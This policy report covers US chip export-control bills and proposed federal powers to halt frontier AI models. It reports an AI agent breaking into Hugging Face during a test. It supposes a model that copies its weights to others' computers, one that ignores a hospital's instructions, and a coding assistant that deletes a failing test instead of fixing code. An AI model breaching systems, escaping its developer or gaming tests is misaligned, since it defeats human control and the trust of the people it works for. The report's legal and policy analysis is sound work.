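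Apple and Google put TikTok back in their app stores in February 2025, after the Justice Department assured them they would not be penalized. In later letters to technology companies, Attorney General Pam Bondi also gave up any claims the government might have had against them. No court ordered the administration to enforce the law. Judges usually leave enforcement decisions to the executive branch, and few people could show that the delay had harmed them in a way a court could fix.

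Trump had a respectable argument for the first delay, since he took office one day after the deadline and wanted time to arrange a sale. But Congress had anticipated that situation and limited how a President could respond, and a year of repeated delays went well beyond those limits.

A ban on chip licenses would be harder to ignore than the TikTok ban. TikTok kept operating because the government did not enforce the law, but under AI OVERWATCH a company would still need a license to ship a restricted chip. To ignore the ban, BIS would have to issue that license despite a legal requirement to "deny all licenses". Courts can enforce a requirement that clear under *ultra vires* review, the narrow test for officials who act outside their legal powers. An American cloud provider might be able to sue if it could show that a sale to China had delayed its own chip order.

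The President could instead promise not to prosecute companies that ship chips without a license. Nvidia would take a big risk by relying on that promise, because ECRA allows five years to bring charges and the next administration could prosecute a sale made in 2027. A presidential pardon could protect Nvidia's executives from prison, but it might not stop the company from losing its export privileges later.

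Companies have relied on a similar promise before, though, when BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule was BIS's own regulation, not an act of Congress, but the episode shows that an industry will readily accept an official promise it likes.

Congress could make the ban harder to evade by giving American chip buyers an explicit right to sue over an illegal license. It could also forbid BIS to spend money on licensing restricted chips. Officials who spend money that Congress has denied them can face discipline and, if they do so willfully, criminal penalties. The Justice Department would still decide whether to prosecute, but a career official might refuse to sign a license that could lead to their own punishment.

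### Chip Security and MATCH

The other two bills would restrain the President less, because they mostly tell the executive branch to control more.

The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips that companies ship abroad. It is a response to smuggling, which Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3. Companies have started to prepare for such a rule. On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud providers outside the United States to use its processor-tracking software, which would make government audits possible.

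Better tracking would show when a chip had gone missing, not whether officials should have approved its sale. But if Commerce had to collect the locations of exported chips, the congressional committees could request that data under ECRA and compare it with what BIS had promised about the buyers.

The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as the Dutch firm ASML and the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would get 150 days to align their own controls with American ones. An earlier version would have banned the servicing of restricted machines in China. Faisal reported that negotiators changed this to allow servicing with American permission.

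That compromise would ease the burden on ASML, but it would also give the President another permission to grant or refuse. A future administration could approve servicing in return for a trade concession from the Netherlands, or for something less defensible. Congress would be tightening controls on China while giving the President the kind of discretion it is trying to limit for chips.

Lawmakers are also trying to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centers. The December terms of AI OVERWATCH include language on these rentals from Senator Dave McCormick (R-Pa.). BIS's November 2026 rule already covers some of them, but a law would give the policy a firmer basis.

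None of the published versions of AI OVERWATCH would have stopped the 2026 decision to let companies in the United Arab Emirates buy AI chips without a license, because the bill covers only China and a few other adversaries. It would loosen controls elsewhere by letting "trusted" American companies send chips to most other countries without a license. BIS would decide which companies qualified. These companies would have to keep at least half of their advanced computing power in the United States, and entities based in China or the other listed countries could own no more than 10 percent of them. The June amendment sets no limit on Emirati investors and has no rule about owners who have paid the President's family.

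### The case against the bills

Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, opposes adding the chip measures to the defense bill. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), he argues that passing the bill without them would protect American technology and avoid harming the chip industry.

Critics of the bills argue that they would reduce American companies' sales, leaving less money for research. Nvidia has already stopped counting on revenue from China, so it would mainly lose the chance to return to a large market later. The MATCH Act could have a bigger immediate effect on ASML, which expected China to provide about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue. Because ASML is Dutch, American lawmakers have less reason to worry about that effect than the Dutch government does.

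A harder objection to answer, also raised in the debate over the H20, is that a ban would push Chinese customers toward Huawei and other local suppliers. Beijing was already encouraging that shift by restricting purchases of the H200, so allowing American sales had not prevented it. Supporters of a ban can also point to the MATCH Act, whose controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to make it harder for Chinese companies to produce substitutes. But equipment controls depend on allies, and they work slowly because Chinese factories already have many of the machines.

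The June amendment treats it as an open question whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own chips if it could buy American ones. Commerce's strategy would have to assess this and compare Chinese and American chip production. Congress would get that analysis only after stopping the sales, though a cautious lawmaker might want it first. A temporary ban is easier to defend on this point, because Congress could use the analysis when deciding whether to extend the ban.

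Opponents also accuse Congress of micromanagement. Technical limits in a law become outdated, and a chip with a TPP of 21,000 may look ordinary in a few years. The executive branch has more engineers and intelligence analysts than a congressional committee, and it can change a rule in a day if a limit turns out to be wrong. The President would also lose leverage in talks with China. In July the Chinese government denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains, so it might retaliate if they pass.

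This argument is right about technical limits but less convincing about bargaining. Supporters see the most powerful chips as a security matter, so they want to keep them out of trade talks. A President who thinks a particular deal is worth the risk can ask Congress to change the law. That would be slow, but a sale of Blackwell chips to China is rarely too urgent to wait for a vote.

Individual members of Congress could also misuse the review. A senator might hold up a chip maker's license to get a factory in their home state, or go easy on a company that employs many constituents. The risk is smaller than with a President, because one member can't block a license without persuading both houses. However, informal holds like those on arms sales could give committee leaders more influence than the bill itself gives them.

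### The defense bill as a vehicle

Supporters chose the NDAA because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. A President who dislikes the chip provisions would have to veto the whole defense bill to stop them. Trump vetoed one in December 2020 over unrelated disputes about social media companies and the names of military bases. Congress overrode the veto, 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate.

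The White House can avoid that choice by getting a provision removed before the final vote, as it did with GAIN AI in 2025. It needed to persuade only the few leaders who negotiated the defense bill. Members who supported GAIN AI then had to vote for the bill without it or oppose military funding and pay raises.

The 2026 bill had less support than usual. The House passed its version in July by only 216 to 212, after Republican leaders arranged to merge it later with a disputed measure on voter eligibility, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). That margin would be too small to override a veto, but a compromise with the Senate normally attracts more votes from both parties.

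By December 4, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the three chip bills in the defense bill, and Scott had approved. The full text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. The bill still needed votes in both houses and the President's signature, so the chip limits were not yet law.

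## Proposed powers to stop a frontier AI model

No federal statute lets a President shut down an American AI model because it is dangerous. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) covers exports, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) requires a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property, and Title I of the Defense Production Act can require companies to supply things but not to stop supplying them. Two House bills from July 2026 and a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress would each create a shutdown power. The three proposals differ most on whether the government has to persuade a judge before it acts.

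### What a President can try now

The Trump administration came close to shutting down a model in June 2026. A Commerce Department letter required a license for foreign users of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company turned both off for everyone.

The legal basis was doubtful. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*, the letter cited ECRA's power to put interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation that BIS wrote to keep goods from foreign military-intelligence users. It is hard to read that regulation as covering every foreigner. ECRA also directs several departments to identify emerging technologies together. S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the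 Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the order's breadth unprecedented.

Commerce withdrew the requirement on June 30, after 18 days. The order meets this report's test for abruptness because the government published no reasons when it acted. Just Security noted speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Kessler said the government based the decision on its own assessment of the models' risks. The public evidence doesn't establish why officials acted.

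An export control is also poorly suited to stopping a frontier model, because a lab that checked its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans, however dangerous the model was.

### The proposals clause by clause

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during an internal security test. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). The bill would give the shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

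The main AI safety bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the same day. It would regulate the largest AI developers more generally. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) describes the emergency power the bill would give Commerce. Politico published Anthropic's draft in October.

The table compares the three. For Anthropic's draft, the entries on duration, appeal and penalty give the general rules for federal court orders.

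| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident that has already occurred, such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
| Who decides | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | The Commerce Secretary, in a written finding | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
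| When a judge acts | After the order | After the order | Before the order |
| Duration | No limit | About 45 days for a provisional order; up to 90 days for a final one, renewable | As long as the court orders |
| Appeal | To DHS within 48 hours; to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days | Expedited court proceedings | To a higher court |
| Reporting | DHS reports each order to Congress, with no deadline | The Government Accountability Office reports yearly to Congress on the outside evaluators | Evaluators report imminent risks to Commerce within 72 hours |
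| Penalty for defiance | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million per violation per day; for willful violations, up to 10 years in prison | Contempt of court |

The figures for the FRONTIER Act's orders and penalties come from a summary by PolicyRisk. The figures for Anthropic's proposed trigger come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which also reports that the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

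The trigger in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is both too narrow and too broad. DHS could not act on a warning, because it must first determine that an incident "has occurred". But the incident need not have hurt anyone. The act defines a loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this definition could include a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. The main safeguard is that DHS's order must be "proportionate" to the incident.

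The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. It applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the Hugging Face breach began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. DHS could argue that the test ended once the agent reached someone else's computers, but an unreleased model would still have no customers or revenue. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because Commerce could also restrict a model's development and internal use.

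### The White House Accord

President Trump has meanwhile obtained voluntary commitments from the companies without a statute, through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed with them on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

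Neither deadline gives the President the power to stop a model, and a company that misses one breaks no law. But the President can still harm the business of a company that refuses. For example, Nvidia needs export licenses, and Anthropic is still trying to overturn its exclusion from the Pentagon's systems.

In June, Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next lab take part, Kessler answered that labs were now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model if its developer stays out, according to S&P Global.

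A President can therefore ask a lab to pause a model and expect the lab to take the request seriously. A request is faster than the procedures in any of the bills, but it leaves no formal order for a judge to review or Congress to receive.

### A model that spreads to outside computers

Suppose a lab's commercial model copies its weights to computers that belong to other people and keeps running there.

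Under the Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security Secretary could consult the two other officials and issue an order within hours. The lab would have to stop the model, preserve its weights and activity records for investigators, and warn its customers. Detection is the weak point because the lab would have 15 days to report the incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could act about as quickly by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary determination.

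Anthropic's draft would be slower, but perhaps not by much. A model that has escaped its developer fits the draft's list of dangers, and a federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order the same day. Commerce would still need evidence that the copies were likely to cause casualties or damage above the thresholds. If experts disagreed, the hearing could take days while the model kept spreading.

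The accord would let the President call the lab's chief executive immediately. That call may be enough to stop the model, because a lab that has lost control of its model has its own reasons to shut it down. A legal order matters most when the lab and the government disagree about the danger.

In each case the government would deal mainly with the lab, which may no longer control the copies. To remove them, the government would need warrants or help from the owners of the computers that hold them. There is a precedent for using warrants, since in 2021 a court let the FBI delete malicious code from hundreds of private servers without asking the owners first.

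### An order against a lab that angers the President

Suppose a lab's chief executive accuses the President of corruption. A week later, the government orders the lab to take its main model offline, citing an incident in which the model did not follow a hospital's instructions but harmed nobody.

The Kill Switch Act would give this lab the least protection. Its definition of a loss of control includes disobeying an operator in a "high-stakes context", so DHS would have a plausible legal basis for an order. The order would take effect immediately and have no end date. The lab could ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would fail automatically if DHS did not answer within five days.

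The lab could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit. The bill does not exempt DHS from the Administrative Procedure Act, so the judges could probably review whether the finding was reasonable and the order proportionate. That is more judicial review than an exporter can get under ECRA. But the same court took four weeks to refuse Anthropic's request for emergency relief after the Pentagon excluded the company. If the lab's model earned $10 billion a year, a four-week shutdown would cost about $770 million in revenue.

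The maximum fine for defying the order during those four weeks would be only $560 million. A rich lab might keep the model running and risk the fine, though the Attorney General could ask a court to make it comply. The FRONTIER Act's prison terms would be a stronger deterrent. That would be useful in a real emergency, but it would be dangerous in this scenario because the emergency isn't real.

The FRONTIER Act would at least require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and one ignored instruction is poor evidence of such a risk. A court would therefore have a clearer reason to reject the order. A provisional order would lapse after about 45 days, but it would still cost this lab about $1.2 billion over that time.

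Under Anthropic's draft, the government would probably lose in court before the model went offline, so the lab would pay legal fees but keep its customers. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

That protection has a large gap, because the President could still avoid the judge by having Commerce send another letter like the one in June. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. The Kill Switch Act wouldn't limit those powers either. Safeguards in a new statute restrain a President only if the statute also limits the older powers, which have fewer safeguards.

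### Review before or after the order

Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft mainly because it would make a dangerous model hard to stop. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry". According to Hashim, Calvin objected that a judge would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public, but not how the public might suffer without one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI criticized another provision, which lets evaluators certify themselves. He expects them to compete by offering labs the cheapest and least bothersome audits. That would also weaken the court process, because Commerce may depend on those evaluators for its evidence.

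Cimino defended court review by saying that the power to halt a model is "substantial" and "should be guarded against abuse". He also said the standard must not be so high that the government can never use the power. When Anthropic took its models offline in June, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

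In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the government should stop a frontier AI model first and debate the decision afterwards, because a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He takes the risk of abuse seriously but thinks a formal power, open to a quick challenge in court, would be better than the improvised one the government used in June.

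He is right that an unnecessary pause is usually easier to remedy than a model's escape. But one of his own examples shows that a judge can review a case beforehand without much delay. Under workplace safety law, the government asks a court to stop an imminent danger, and the judge can act before the employer is told. The standard of proof and which side has to sue may therefore matter more than the few hours a judge needs.

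A compromise would let the government act first but make the order expire after a few days unless a judge extends it. Similarly, a restraining order that a federal judge grants without hearing the other side normally lasts no more than 14 days, with one extension of the same length. For the lab with the $10 billion model, a seven-day limit would reduce the cost of an abusive order to about $190 million.

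Such a limit might also answer a constitutional objection. In 2024 Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called an earlier model bill, written by a different group, an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *RTFB*). A prior restraint stops speech before it happens, and the First Amendment rarely allows one. A court might not treat running a model as speech, especially if the order responds to a cyberattack and not to the model's opinions. If it did, the closest precedent would be *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court held that a film censor must go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft sets out a similar procedure, while the Kill Switch Act makes the company sue and sets no time limit.

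Civil libertarians have another reason to object to the Kill Switch Act. After an incident, DHS could order a company to cut off any account that the Secretary considers a risk, including a risk of violating the company's terms of service. Only the company can challenge the order, not the account's owner. A President could use this power against a newspaper or a campaign group without shutting down the model for anyone else.

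TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warned that a shutdown could interrupt the operations of businesses that depend on AI. The bill would require DHS to consider moving such users to a backup or an older version of the model, but would not require the move.

### Who else could stop a model

State governments could be a second check if federal officials refused to act against a friendly lab. Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Cimino has promised to revise the draft's wording on state law, in particular so that states keep a role in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model.

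The FRONTIER Act as introduced would also bar states from adding several kinds of duties for AI developers. Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan proposed on November 19 to keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law would. Trahan had not published new bill text by the end of the month.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the session ends. If Congress does not, he will have more influence over the agenda from January, when he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus. Semafor considered a different bill the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still drafting that bill, which Cruz said would address catastrophic biological and nuclear threats.
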